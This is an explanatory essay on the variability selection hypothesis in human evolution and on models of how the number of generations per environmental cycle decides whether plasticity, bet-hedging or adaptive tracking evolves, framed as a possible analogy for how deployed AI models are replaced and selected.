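# How fast conditions change for deployed AI models, compared with how fast the models are replaced and selected

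## What variability selection is and why timescales matter to it

Variability selection is a form of natural selection in which repeated, inconsistent changes in the environment favour adaptable organisms over organisms specialised for any one set of conditions. Richard Potts, a paleoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed it in 1996 to explain how the human lineage became so versatile. There is an apparent parallel in artificial intelligence, because deployed models meet new users, tools, competitors and rules, and companies eventually replace them. Whether an unstable market will select for flexible AI, much as an unstable climate may have selected for flexible human ancestors, depends largely on how fast conditions change compared with how fast each generation replaces the last.

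Natural selection requires that individuals in a population differ, that offspring inherit some of those differences, and that the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. When all three conditions hold, the more successful variants become more common over the generations without anybody choosing them.

Textbook examples usually also assume that the environment stays the same. Desmond's *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity* mentions two of the best known: moths on trees that are either sooty or clean, and Darwin's wolves, which live either in mountains or in lowlands. Each variety suits one setting. Desmond argues that this way of thinking long led biologists to dismiss plasticity as noise in development. Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype (one set of genes) to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. In variability selection,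 this capacity is instead something that selection can build.

### Potts's hypothesis

Potts formed the idea at Olorgesailie, a basin in southern Kenya whose sediments cover about a million years. In a 2016 interview with the website Climate.gov, *Climate and human evolution*, he recalls that he firmly believed the savanna hypothesis when he began work there in the mid-1980s. In that hypothesis, the gradual drying of Africa pushed human ancestors onto grassland and so produced upright walking, tools and large brains. But the rock layers recorded a large lake, then no lake, a volcanic eruption, the lake again, a severe drought, and the lake once more. They showed neither a stable habitat for anything to adapt to nor a trend in one direction.

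The fossils were just as much of a problem. The dominant zebras, elephants and pigs were specialised grazers, and they died out about half a million years ago, while smaller relatives that could change their diet survived. Potts's favourite example is a pair of baboons. *Theropithecus* was large, and the wear on its teeth shows that it ate grass. Its lineage kept growing larger as it coped with tough, abundant grass, but it disappeared from southern Kenya and most of East Africa about 500,000 years ago. Its relative *Papio*, the common baboon, eats nearly anything and still lives there.

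A population in stable conditions can become ever more closely adapted to them, as *Theropithecus* did to eating grass. If conditions change in one direction for a long time, inherited traits can change with them, which is roughly what the savanna hypothesis proposes for human ancestors. In both situations, the same traits remain useful for many generations. Variability selection requires the advantage of a trait to reverse repeatedly and by a large amount, so that traits tied to a single habitat eventually give way to traits that worked across several.

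*Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (Potts, 1998) also distinguishes variability selection from adaptation to the seasons. Wet and dry months can differ enormously, but every generation lives through both, so ordinary selection can fit an organism to the pattern. Potts's hypothesis concerns changes slow enough that different generations of the same lineage live under markedly different conditions. It therefore depends on conditions changing slowly relative to an organism's lifespan.

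### The timescale puzzle

The main climate cycle in tropical East Africa comes from a slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which takes about 21,000 years and changes which season falls when the Earth is closest to the sun. The wobble strengthens and weakens the monsoon, and lakes fill and dry with it. Maslin, Shultz and Trauth (2015), in *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution*, describe five successive lakes in one Kenyan basin between 2.7 and 2.55 million years ago, spaced about 23,000 years apart.

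If a human generation is 20 to 30 years, a 21,000-year cycle spans roughly 700 to 1,000 generations. Nearly everyone therefore lives entirely within one phase of the cycle and never needs the ability to cope with the other.

Flexibility usually has drawbacks. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal that eats everything is seldom the best at eating grass. Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, accept that flexible organisms can be less fit than specialists in the habitat that exists at the time. If the flexible type had just 1% fewer offspring per generation through a calm phase of 500 generations, its numbers relative to the specialists would fall by a factor of about 150. Natural selection does not preserve a type because it will be useful in the next drought, and Potts agrees that the adaptations he has in mind "do not anticipate future conditions".

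Climate.gov asked him how an animal that lives 40 years could adapt to a change that takes thousands. In *Climate and human evolution* he answers that the population's capacity to adjust evolves, not the individual. Sexual reproduction reshuffles DNA in every generation. Some of the new combinations allow a more flexible diet or behaviour, which gives a small advantage in new or variable surroundings, and these combinations spread over many generations. On this account, adaptability accumulates during long unstable eras and cannot arise in an environment that is stable or changes steadily in one direction.

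The answer explains how slow change can alter a gene pool, but it doesn't fully explain how flexible variants survive the stable periods between swings. Their advantage appears mainly at the transitions, so it has to outweigh the losses of every generation in between. It may do so if flexibility is only a slight disadvantage in stable periods, or if specialists die out completely when the habitat changes, leaving flexible variants without those competitors in the next stable period. The swings may also be much more abrupt than the length of the cycle suggests. Maslin and colleagues report that some ancient lake deposits lack shallow-water algae, a sign that the lakes filled within a few hundred years, which is ten or twenty human generations rather than a thousand. They also report that a lake could then expand and contract erratically for up to 2,000 years before it dried.

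Potts and Faith also cite experiments on bacteria in which a strain at a clear competitive disadvantage succeeded because it had more potential to adapt further. This is evidence that a strain can do worse in the short run and still win in the long run. But that potential lay in later mutations, and a lineage that keeps evolving new specializations differs from an organism that can adjust within its own lifetime.

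As Desmond observes, all natural environments vary, so variability explains little until we specify its pattern. The most important part of the pattern here is the number of generations per cycle, which in mathematical models largely determines whether flexible or specialised types prevail.

### How well the hominin evidence holds up

Hominins are humans and their extinct upright-walking relatives, back to the split from the chimpanzee lineage. The most systematic test of the variability selection hypothesis in hominins is based on changes in the shape of the Earth's orbit. These changes occur over periods of about 100,000 and 413,000 years, and wet and dry swings grow stronger when the orbit is more elongated. From this, Potts and Faith calculated 32 stages of high climate variability in the past five million years. They concentrated on the eight longest, each of which lasted more than 192,000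 years, or about nine repeats of the 21,000-year cycle.

The calculated stages match the geology reasonably well. The variability of dust blown from Africa into the Arabian Sea rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 transitions between stages. The variability in the colour of Mediterranean mud, which reflects the flow of the Nile, did so at 37 of 59. At Olorgesailie, 21 of 30 large reorganisations of the landscape happened between 1.1 and 0.9 million years ago, inside one of the eight stages.

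Potts and Faith then asked whether evolutionary events cluster in those stages. Eight of nine hominin species in their East African sample first appear in one of the stages, as do six of seven milestones in toolmaking and migration. Because the eight stages take up 43% of the whole period, some overlap would occur by chance, so they placed the events at random 5,000 times. The random placements matched or exceeded the observed overlap 2.4% of the time for the species and 4.1% for the milestones. Better fossil preservation in unstable periods does not seem to explain the clustering, since at Hadar in Ethiopia, finds per unit of time are about four times rarer in the unstable stage than in the rest of the sequence.

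But these samples are small, and the dates change as new fossils are found. If redating one fossil reduced the eight matches to seven, the probability of doing at least that well by chance would be about one in ten, by a simple binomial calculation. Extinctions show no pattern. Four of seven last appearances fall in the long unstable stages, and chance alone would produce at least that many 69% of the time. This counts slightly against the hypothesis, because its founding example is a specialist baboon that died out while its more flexible relative survived.

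Evidence from Olorgesailie gives the hypothesis more support. Erosion has removed the rocks there from between 500,000 and 320,000 years ago, the period in which handaxes gave way to the smaller, more varied tools of the Middle Stone Age. Potts, Dommain and colleagues (2020), in *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution*, filled the gap with a 139-metre core drilled about 24 kilometres away. They found that the supply of water and vegetation, which had been fairly stable, began to fluctuate more and more widely from about 400,000 years ago. About 85% of the mammal species in the area turned over between 394,000 and 320,000 years ago, and grazers heavier than 900 kilograms vanished. People who had carried stone no more than 5 kilometres now obtained obsidian from 25 to 95 kilometres away, which suggests exchange between distant groups. These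 changes are what we would expect if unstable resources favoured versatility. However, the evidence covers only one region and one transition, and movements of the Earth's crust broke up the landscape at the same time, so climate was not the only cause of the instability.

In *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution*, Cohen, Du and colleagues (2022) found no statistically significant relationship between environmental variability and the rates at which African mammal species arose or died out. They consider this inconsistent with variability selection as an explanation for the origin and extinction of species, though such a test could miss selection for flexibility within a species. There may be too few fossils of our own genus to settle the matter. The analysis in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution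 in Homo* had little statistical power to detect an effect of long-term climate variability.

A swing in the climate does not always change the conditions that decide which animals survive. Doiron, Colcord and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarker δ13C values record consistent savanna vegetation and variable alkalinity*, studied 40,000 years of lake mud from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, laid down roughly 1.9 million years ago, near the start of one of the eight stages. The lake shrank and turned alkaline in dry intervals, but the carbon signature of waxes from land plants was almost identical in wet and dry ones. Hominins there had unreliable water but a steady mix of woodland and grassland. Potts had recognised the general problem that a species can follow its preferred habitat as that habitat shifts, and so experience far less change than the climate record suggests.

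The broadest recent criticism comes from Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of the main explanations of human evolution. They credit Potts with a cause that researchers can measure independently of the human fossils, which is more than most rival hypotheses offer. But they object that alternating stable and unstable stages do not push evolution in any one direction, while brain size, technology and foraging range changed largely one way over two million years. They add that other African mammals lived through the same climate without becoming anything like humans, that variability does not supply the energy a larger brain requires, and that the stages leave out later developments such as farming. Ben-Dor and Barkai have a rival theory to promote, in which hunters steadily ran out of large prey, and they allow that Potts may never have meant to explain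 the whole trajectory. Their point about direction is still a strong argument against variability selection as a complete theory of human evolution. It is a much weaker argument against the narrower claim that unstable conditions can favour adaptability, which is the claim that might carry over to AI.

### What would count as a generation for an AI model

A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved version of those weights that a company can put into service. Fine-tuning means training a checkpoint further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples, to change how it behaves. A provider deploys a model by releasing it for use in a chatbot, in another product or through an interface that other companies' software can call, and retires it by withdrawing it from service. A deployed model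 with fixed weights can still behave very differently when given different instructions, documents or tools, which is the nearest thing it has to plasticity.

Deployment conditions correspond fairly naturally to climate: the users and their tasks, the tools and interfaces, the competitors, and the rules that apply to the model. It is much harder to say what corresponds to a generation. In baboons, copying, variation and selection all happen through birth and death, so a biologist can count generations without having to decide what a generation is. For AI models, these processes can happen separately. A company can release a successor and keep the old model running beside it, or replace a checkpoint while the product keeps its name. Customers can abandon one model for another on a day when nobody releases or retires anything. Each of these events could mark a new generation, and they may happen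 at different rates. Possibly none of them does, because people design AI models deliberately and researchers disagree about whether such systems undergo natural selection at all.

The kind of change matters as well as its speed. If deployment conditions shift once and permanently, a model specialized for the new conditions is enough. If they move steadily in one direction, each model only has to suit current conditions better than the previous model does. Potts's reasoning applies only where conditions swing, so that what worked before stops working and may later work again. Applying it to deployed AI therefore requires establishing which process, if any, corresponds to a generation, and whether conditions swing at a suitable rate relative to that process.

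## How the number of generations per cycle decides what evolves

When a cycle of change takes only a few generations, every lineage soon meets the conditions it handles worst, but when it takes a thousand generations, specialists can take over the population long before conditions change. Both effects follow from arithmetic, and four biologists used a simulation model to find what evolves at cycle lengths between these two.

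### Why specialists lose when conditions alternate quickly

Suppose good and bad generations alternate. A specialist multiplies by 1.6 in a good generation and by 0.5 in a bad one, while a generalist multiplies by 1.0 in both. The specialist's arithmetic mean is 1.05, so it appears to have a 5% advantage. But 100 specialists become 160 after a good generation and 80 after the next bad one, while 100 generalists are still 100. After ten such pairs, about 11 specialists remain.

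The ordinary average misleads here because each generation multiplies the result of the one before. The appropriate average is the geometric mean, the constant factor that would produce the same total growth. For the specialist it is the square root of 1.6 × 0.5, or about 0.89, which is below the generalist's 1.0. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, approximates the geometric mean as μ − σ²/2μ, where μ is the arithmetic mean and σ² is the variance, a measure of how widely the results spread. The specialist's variance is about 0.30, which gives 0.91. A type can therefore lose in the long run purely because its success varies too much.

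This is the basis of bet-hedging, in which a type has lower average success but does not fail badly in any one condition. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, illustrate it with an annual plant that faces wet and dry years at random, in equal proportion. A wet-year specialist scores 1 in wet years and 0.6 in dry ones, while a dry-year specialist scores 1 in dry years and 0.58 in wet ones. A generalist that scores 0.785 every year has a lower arithmetic mean than either specialist but a higher geometric mean, so it eventually replaces both. Biologists call the generalist's strategy conservative bet-hedging.

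A fourth genotype uses diversifying bet-hedging. It cannot sense what kind of year is coming, but every year 44% of its seeds develop into the dry-year form and the rest into the wet-year form. Some of its offspring do badly every year, but never all of them, and its geometric mean of 0.795 is the highest of the four. Neither form of bet-hedging requires information about the future, whereas plasticity is useful only if some cue reveals which conditions to prepare for.

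The geometric mean is less general than it may seem as a guide to what evolves. *On geometric mean fitness* (Autzen and Okasha, 2022) traces the rule to attempts to understand selection in fluctuating environments, where the simplest case is a large asexual population with non-overlapping generations and no limit on its numbers. Frank considers the rule misleading about as often as it is helpful. When types compete for limited resources, each type's success depends on how common the others are, and fluctuations tend to favour whichever type is rare.

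### When good conditions last too long

The generalist won in the first example because bad generations kept coming. Suppose instead that conditions stay good in a habitat that supports 10,000 individuals, starting with half specialists and half generalists. The ratio of specialists to generalists then grows by a factor of 1.6 every generation, so the expected number of generalists after n generations is 10,000/(1 + 1.6ⁿ). That is about 90 after ten generations and 0.8 after twenty, so the population can lose all its generalists before bad conditions return.

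The geometric mean still gives the right forecast for the specialists. When a long bad period arrives, their number halves every generation, and after 14 generations the expected number of survivors is below one. But by then there may be no generalists left to benefit. Selection can only favour flexible types that are still present when conditions change, so it can't favour them if conditions change so slowly that they die out first.

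A larger population raises the limit only a little. With a million individuals instead of 10,000, the generalists last about 30 generations instead of 20, because the time to loss grows with the logarithm of the population. The generalists' disadvantage in good conditions matters far more. If they had 10% fewer offspring than specialists in those conditions, they would last nearly 90 generations in the population of 10,000, and with 1% fewer they would last about 900. *Fluctuating selection* (Bell, 2010) reports that biologists used to assume such differences were a fraction of 1%, but field studies have since shown that 10% is not unusual. In the hominin example, a 1% disadvantage over the calm phase of 500 generations would leave around 65 generalists among 10,000, which is enough for them to recover.

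*The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007) gives a fuller model, in which a rare environmental change kills every individual that lacks plasticity, the strongest possible selection for it. Between changes, plasticity erodes because individuals without it have a reproductive advantage s and mutations destroy it at rate m. The expected time until plasticity disappears depends mainly on 1/(m + s/2) and, again, only logarithmically on population size.

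For plasticity to last around a hundred million generations in a single population, this expected time has to be more than 18 times the average gap between changes. The factor is this large because changes come at random, so over that many generations some gaps will be many times longer than average. If the species is split into several partly separate populations, a factor of 1.3 is enough, presumably because populations that keep their plasticity can recolonise places where others died out.

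The term m in that formula means that plasticity can disappear even if it does not reduce fitness. Under good laboratory conditions, the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* does not need its ability to form dormant spores. In *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation*, Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007) analysed five experimental populations that lost this ability. The accumulation of harmful mutations was enough to explain the loss in four of them, and they found evidence that selection had contributed only in the fifth.

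Bet-hedging is also less likely to evolve in the first place when the conditions it protects against are rare. According to the approximate formula in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007), selection favours bet-hedging by a factor of ten in a population of 10,000 only if those conditions recur at least once every 3,200 generations or so.

McEnany and Good (2026), in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, distinguish three situations. If conditions change faster than selection can alter the population, geometric mean fitness largely determines which mutations succeed. If they change more slowly than a mutation takes to spread through the whole population, only the current conditions matter. In between, a mutation can become much more or less common during each phase but still has to survive several phases before it takes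 over.

Their main result for this intermediate situation is that, in very large populations where many beneficial mutations compete at once, a specialist mutation can be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as a generalist one with the same geometric mean. The specialist can win even if its geometric mean is lower. A mutation that does very well in the current phase soon has many carriers, so further beneficial mutations are more likely to arise among them. These mutations remain useful after conditions reverse, so the early lead compounds.

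The advantage of rare specialist mutations depends on Δs, half the difference between a mutation's effects in the two conditions, multiplied by the length of a phase in generations. If this product is 10, McEnany and Good's formula makes the specialist mutation about 15 times as likely to take over. If it is well below 1, the advantage disappears. They regard these conditions as especially relevant to microbes, which have enormous populations and short generations. The result is weaker evidence about large animals, but it shows that quick alternation doesn't always favour generalists.

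### Only shared conditions compound

So far every individual has faced the same conditions at the same time. Now suppose good and bad conditions exist side by side, and in each generation half of the specialists land in good places and half in bad ones. As a group they multiply by 1.05 every generation, so after 20 generations 100 specialists have become about 265. Under alternating shared conditions they would have fallen to 11, although each individual faces the same odds in both cases.

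The ecologist Richard Levins introduced the idea of environmental grain. An environment is fine-grained if an individual meets its different conditions within one life, and coarse-grained if an individual meets only one of them while its descendants may meet another. According to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, Levins wanted to know why not every species is a flexible generalist, given that all environments vary, and his models assumed that being good in one environment makes an organism worse in another. He also distinguished variation across places from variation over time. Variation across places is often fine-grained for a lineage, because its members spread out and meet every condition in the same generation.

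Frank expresses the difference in terms of correlation. The variance that counts against a type is ρσ², where σ² is the variance in an individual's success and ρ is the correlation between the success of different individuals of that type. If they all succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and the full variance counts against the type. If their success is independent, ρ is one divided by the number of individuals, so in a large population almost none of it does. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, credits this principle to John Gillespie, who showed in the 1970s that selection against variation within a generation weakens in proportion to population size.

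A female who divides her eggs between two nests therefore gains less than the proverb about eggs and baskets implies. Starrfelt and Kokko point out that if floods strike nests independently, the successes of some single-nest mothers in a large population balance the failures of others. If building a second nest even slightly reduced the number of offspring a female could raise, the habit would disappear. Bet-hedging would help much more if one flood could destroy every nest in the region in the same year, but it would have to come from a trait that does not depend on those nests.

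Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, tested both kinds of grain in simulated populations of up to 5,000 individuals. A safe option always yielded 1.8, while a risky one yielded either 0.2 or 3.8, averaging 2.0. When each individual chose once in its life and all risk-takers got the same outcome, the populations evolved to choose the safe option. When each risk-taker's outcome was independent, they evolved to take the risk, although about half of the individuals then hardly reproduced. With ten choices per life, they evolved to take the risk even when outcomes were shared, because gains and losses within a life add up and largely even out before reproduction.

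Variation therefore compounds from generation to generation only if it occurs over time and the members of a type share it. Even then, Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) note in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, selection within a single generation gives plasticity no advantage if conditions change more slowly than generations do. Variation across places can also preserve variety. In Frank's analysis, specialists for different conditions can coexist indefinitely if numbers are limited separately in each of many places, because the rarer type has an advantage in each place.

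### A model that includes every response

The calculations above pit two or three fixed types against each other. Botero, Weissing and colleagues, in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (2015), instead let plasticity, bet-hedging and adaptive tracking evolve in the same simulated population. Their organisms have to cope with a temperature that follows this equation:

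E(t) = A · sin(2πt/LR) + B · ε

E(t) is the state of the environment at time t. The sine term is a regular cycle, ε is random noise, and A and B set how much each contributes. L is the length of a life in time steps, which is five for every organism. R, the relative timescale, is the number of generations per environmental cycle, so one full cycle takes L × R time steps. An organism experiences a whole cycle at R = 1 and a hundredth of one at R = 100. Because R is measured in generations rather than years, the same results apply to short-lived and long-lived species.

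The other main quantity is predictability, P. Before each time step, the organisms receive a cue, such as day length, that may forecast the temperature. The cue is a random number with mean P × E, where E is the coming temperature, and standard deviation (1 − P)/3. It equals E when P = 1 and carries no information about E when P = 0.

What evolves is insulation, which stands for anything that helps an organism cope with temperature, from thick fur to sweating. On the model's scale, insulation works best when its value equals that of the temperature. Seven inherited traits determine it:

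- Two baseline levels of insulation, I₀ and I₀′, belong to two alternative rules for development.
- Two slopes, b and b′, set how strongly insulation responds to the cue under each rule. Under the first rule, for example, insulation is I₀ + b × the cue.
- The trait h is the probability that an individual is born with the first rule and not the second, so one genotype can produce two kinds of offspring.
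- The trait s switches plasticity on or off. Without it, the organism ignores the cue and keeps its baseline insulation.
- The trait a is the probability that a plastic organism readjusts at each step after development. If a is zero, it keeps the form it developed at the start of life.

An organism's payoff is exp(−0.25 × M), where M is the total mismatch between its insulation and the temperature over its life. For plastic organisms, the ability to develop flexibly lowers the payoff by 0.02, and every later adjustment lowers it by another 0.01. Payoffs determine the expected number of offspring, and each inherited trait has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mutating. Botero and colleagues simulated populations of 5,000 for 50,000 generations, 100 times for each combination of R and P.

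The first simulations tested whether it matters if conditions vary regularly or at random. Pure noise and a fast regular cycle both produced fixed insulation suited to the average temperature when cues were uninformative, and plasticity when cues were perfect. A regular cycle does not help an organism that cannot tell which phase is coming, so the remaining simulations used a regular cycle without noise (A = 1, B = 0) and varied only R and P.

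### What wins at each combination of R and P

For most combinations, all 100 runs ended with the same response. The table summarises the regions and gives examples from nature that Botero and colleagues consider consistent with them.

| Generations per cycle (R) | Cues | What evolves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Good | Reversible plasticity | Hibernation |
| Larger, including 100 | Good | Plasticity only in development | Water fleas that grow protective helmets where predatory fish live |
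| About 1 or less | Poor | Conservative bet-hedging | Cooperative breeding |
| About 3, and still at 100 | Poor | Diversifying bet-hedging | Bacteria that switch surface fibres on and off |
| About 1,000 | Poor | Adaptive tracking | Slow shifts in birds' migration dates |

The payoff formula shows why each response does best in its own region. At R = 1, an organism with fixed, average insulation goes through both extremes in its short life and receives about 46% of the maximum payoff. One that follows perfect cues and adjusts at every step loses at most 0.07, so it keeps at least 93%, about twice as much.

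At R = 100, the temperature barely changes during a lifetime. An organism that sets its insulation correctly at the start and never adjusts it loses at most 3% of the maximum payoff to later mismatch, while four further adjustments would reduce its payoff by 4% of the maximum. Reversible plasticity is therefore not worthwhile, but plasticity in development still is, because different generations live at very different temperatures. When cues are less reliable, some adjustments are mistakes, so reversible plasticity stops being worthwhile at a lower R.

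When cues are poor, plasticity brings errors and other drawbacks but little benefit, and the best response depends on how much of the cycle one organism lives through. At R = 1, each life includes every condition, so an average amount of insulation keeps the total mismatch low. At R = 3, some individuals live mostly in one half of the cycle and others mostly in the other.

When an extreme temperature lasts for an organism's whole life, average insulation gives it 29% of the maximum payoff. A genotype that produces equal numbers of offspring suited to each extreme averages 54%, because half of them match the temperature perfectly and the other half get 8%. This strategy, called diversifying bet-hedging, is therefore the better response when a lifetime is too short to span the cycle.

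Adaptive tracking requires enough time for new mutations to arise and spread. A typical mutation in the model changes insulation by about 0.05, and the best value moves by 2 from one extreme to the other, so the population needs about 40 typical mutations in half a cycle. At R = 1,000, there are 12 or 13 generations for each mutation. At R = 100 there is just over one, so tracking cannot keep up. Where tracking works, the population still lags somewhat behind the temperature, but it avoids the fitness penalties of plasticity and the poorly matched offspring of diversifying bet-hedging.

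The exact boundaries depend on the costs that Botero and colleagues chose. When they doubled either cost of plasticity, plasticity evolved only with better cues. But the overall arrangement stayed the same under several changes to the model, including a different relationship between genes and insulation and an advantage for rare forms.

### Why populations collapse at the boundaries

In the simulations described so far, the population stayed at 5,000. To find out what happens when the pattern of change itself shifts, Botero and colleagues let the population shrink and gave a perfectly matched organism an average of 2.2 offspring. They then moved populations that had evolved under one combination of R and P to a neighbouring combination and followed them for 1,000 generations.

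Populations usually coped with even large shifts within a region, but shifts across a boundary, even very small ones, often led to extinction. In one example at R = 1, predictability fell from 0.3 to 0.2. This difference is hard to see on a graph of cues and temperatures, but it moved the population from the reversible plasticity region into the bet-hedging region. The population shrank immediately and died out in most runs.

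One reason is that some regions are harsh even for well-adapted populations. At R = 1, fixed, average insulation yields 46% of the maximum payoff, or about 1.02 offspring per organism out of a possible 2.2, which is barely enough to replace the parents. A population that arrives with an unsuitable response has no surplus offspring to make up for its losses.

The other reason is genetic. To move from plasticity to bet-hedging, a population must stop responding to cues and change almost every other trait, and it produces fewer of the necessary mutations as it shrinks. The reverse move is also dangerous because a mutation that turns on plasticity usually does harm until the slope and baseline have evolved to suit it. By contrast, populations moved fairly easily between reversible and developmental plasticity, which differ mainly in the trait a. In some runs the right mutations appeared in time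 for the population to recover, but the difficulty of switching strategies makes success under one pattern of change poor evidence that a population could handle another.

### Applying R to slow and irregular change

Bell argues that real environments vary on every timescale at once, and that a long enough fluctuation looks like a steady trend to the organisms living through it. The same animal can face daily, yearly and orbital cycles, each with its own R, and it may need reversible plasticity for one and adaptive tracking for another. Generation length can also evolve, so R can be partly a result of evolution as well as a cause of it. *The coevolution of lifespan and reversible plasticity* describes a model in which plasticity can select for longer lives, while slow fluctuations select against reversible plasticity and favour a faster life.

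For hominins, the 21,000-year climate cycle corresponds to an R of roughly 700 to 1,000. With poor cues, the closest result in Botero and colleagues' model is adaptive tracking rather than flexibility. They cite the rise of African mammals adapted to dry conditions, including hominins, as a likely case of tracking. They group cognitive ability with reversible plasticity, and link its evolution to intense, short-term variation that is only moderately predictable. If that is right, large brains evolved mainly in response to changes within a lifetime, and the slow cycle Potts emphasises mattered less than he supposes.

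However, the African climate may not have followed a smooth curve. Tracking works in the model because the best trait value moves gradually, and it could fail if the same change came all at once. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* reports a temperature experiment in which theory predicted that populations would track slow, predictable fluctuations, but outcomes differed among the populations, possibly because the swings were too large. Some ancient East African lakes filled within ten or twenty human generations. That short period may have mattered more to the animals around them than the length of the full cycle.

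## How flexibility evolves when change is slower than a lifetime

An individual that lives through only one phase of a slow cycle gains nothing from being able to cope with the other phase. If that ability has any drawback, selection should remove it in each settled period and adapt the population afresh after each swing. Botero and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, called adaptive tracking, for slow cycles with poor cues. Variability selection requires the same cycles to produce flexibility instead.

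Some organisms have this kind of flexibility. Rago and colleagues mention short-lived species that develop different forms in different seasons. The difficulty is explaining how selection can build an ability that lowers success in each generation, and determining how slow the change can be before that explanation fails.

### Selection among lineages

The usual explanation is that an allele, or variant of a gene, outlives the individuals that carry it, so its success depends on more than one lifetime. Some carriers of an allele for plasticity live in wet periods and others in dry ones. Across all these periods, the allele may leave more descendants than any allele for a fixed trait, even though some fixed trait does better in each settled period. Rago and colleagues call this lineage selection, meaning natural selection among several alleles that all persist for many generations.

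Lineage selection only works if the competing alleles persist through more than one change in conditions. Small populations lose alleles by chance, and strong selection eliminates the plastic ones before their advantage appears. Rago and colleagues point out that rapid environmental change tends to shrink populations and strengthen selection. If lineage selection were the only explanation, flexibility would be least likely to evolve in rapidly changing environments, where populations most need it.

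### Plasticity as a by-product

Rago and colleagues propose that plasticity can evolve without any competition among long-lived lineages. In their model, an organism inherits a baseline a and a slope b, and develops a trait with the value

P = a + b × C

where C is a cue from the environment. There are ten environmental states, each with its own cue and its own best trait value, which always equals 6 − 2C. An organism with a = 6 and b = −2 is therefore right in every state. One with b = 0 ignores the cue and can be right in only one. K is the number of generations that each state lasts. Most of the simulated populations had 1,000 asexual organisms, and every offspring differed slightly from its parent in both a and b, typically by about 0.01.

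Plasticity lowers an organism's performance by 0.1 for each unit of slope, whatever the conditions. Under the model's fitness formula, a fully plastic organism is only about 61% as fit as a non-plastic one that matches the current state. Even so, Rago and colleagues calculated that plasticity had the higher long-term fitness in every setting they simulated. If plasticity failed to evolve, the reason could not be that tracking was the better strategy.

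When every organism experienced all ten states in its lifetime (K = 0.1), the population reached the ideal slope and baseline in under 3,000 generations. The population also evolved the ideal plasticity when the state changed once per generation (K = 1), although no organism experienced more than one state. When the state changed every 4,000 generations, the average slope ended at zero and the population tracked the changes.

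They then ruled out lineage selection by letting only one genotype exist at a time. The program produced a single mutant, kept it if it did better in the current state, and otherwise discarded it, so two alleles could never compete across a change of conditions. Plasticity still evolved at K = 1 and still failed to evolve at K = 40,000.

Just after each change, the trait is far from its new best value. Altering the slope by 0.01 moves the trait by 0.01 × C, where C is the cue and averages 1. For a slope mutation in the right direction, the gain from a better match is therefore typically about ten times the added penalty for plasticity. Selection favours plasticity for a while, but only as one way to reach the current target. Once the population reaches that target, the slope brings only the penalty, and mutants with a flatter slope and a compensating baseline take over.

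If the state lasts long enough, the slope falls to zero and the population has no plasticity left when the state next changes. If the state changes sooner, the population keeps part of its slope, and selection in the new state corrects it a little further. Only the combination that fits all ten states needs no more correction, so many incomplete adjustments gradually lead towards it, provided some plasticity remains at each change.

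Whether plasticity evolves depends on how much genetic change a population accumulates in each period, and the period's length is only one influence on that amount. Plasticity had failed to evolve when each state lasted 4,000 generations. When Rago and colleagues reran that case with mutations a hundred times smaller, plasticity did evolve, though it took much longer. They describe the amount of genetic change per period as a learning rate, a term from machine learning. A system with a high learning rate changes so much after each example that it fits the latest one at the expense of the others.

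The by-product explanation fails when populations are large, mutations have large effects, selection is strong or change is rare, because each of these helps a population reach the short-term optimum and lose its plasticity before conditions change again. Large populations favor the lineage-selection explanation, because they preserve more alleles for lineage selection to act on, but strong selection works against both explanations.

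The result shows that slow change does not rule out the evolution of plasticity that carries a fitness penalty, but it doesn't show that the African climate changed fast enough for this to happen. With mutations of the standard size, Rago and colleagues report on states that last 1 generation and 4,000 generations. Half of the 21,000-year climate cycle is roughly 350 to 500 human generations, which falls between the two. The model also assumes a perfectly reliable cue, and it is unclear what, apart from the conditions themselves, could have indicated the phase of the cycle to a developing hominin.

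The model's cost of plasticity may also be unrealistic. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that empirical studies have found no such cost for most traits, and without it, plasticity evolves in their model at any learning rate. But they argue that misleading cues, or limits on how far an organism can adjust, would have the same effect as a direct cost.

### Experiments with algae and flies

Microbes reproduce quickly enough for biologists to watch plasticity evolve. Schaum and Collins (2014), in *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, grew 16 lineages of the single-celled alga *Ostreococcus* for 400 generations. They kept some cultures at a steady carbon dioxide level, either the present level or the one forecast for 2100. In others, they set the level to a new random value each week, which is several generations. They measured plasticity as the change in oxygen production when carbon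 dioxide rose.

When carbon dioxide fluctuated near the present level, plasticity increased in 11 of the 16 lineages, did not change in two and decreased in three. Average plasticity was about 1.7 times the starting value. When carbon dioxide fluctuated around the future level, plasticity rose in 56% of lineages. By comparison, when carbon dioxide stayed steady at the present level, plasticity rose in only four lineages and stayed the same in twelve. Fluctuation therefore made an increase much more likely, though not certain.

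Plasticity did not hold back genetic change. In the cultures that fluctuated around the future level, a lineage's initial plasticity explained up to 47% of the variation in how much its growth rate evolved. Because conditions changed every few generations, the experiment supports the idea that plasticity evolves when change is slightly slower than a lifetime, but it doesn't show what happens when change takes hundreds of generations.

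*Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* compared fast and slow temperature changes in diatoms. Six populations switched between 22°C and 32°C every three or four generations, and six others switched every 30 to 40. After 300 generations, the populations on the fast schedule had 1.5 to 2.9 times the plasticity of their ancestor. On the slow schedule, three populations also evolved high plasticity and grew better at 32°C, while three remained much less plastic and grew better at 22°C. These two slow-schedule groups separated after about 150 generations.

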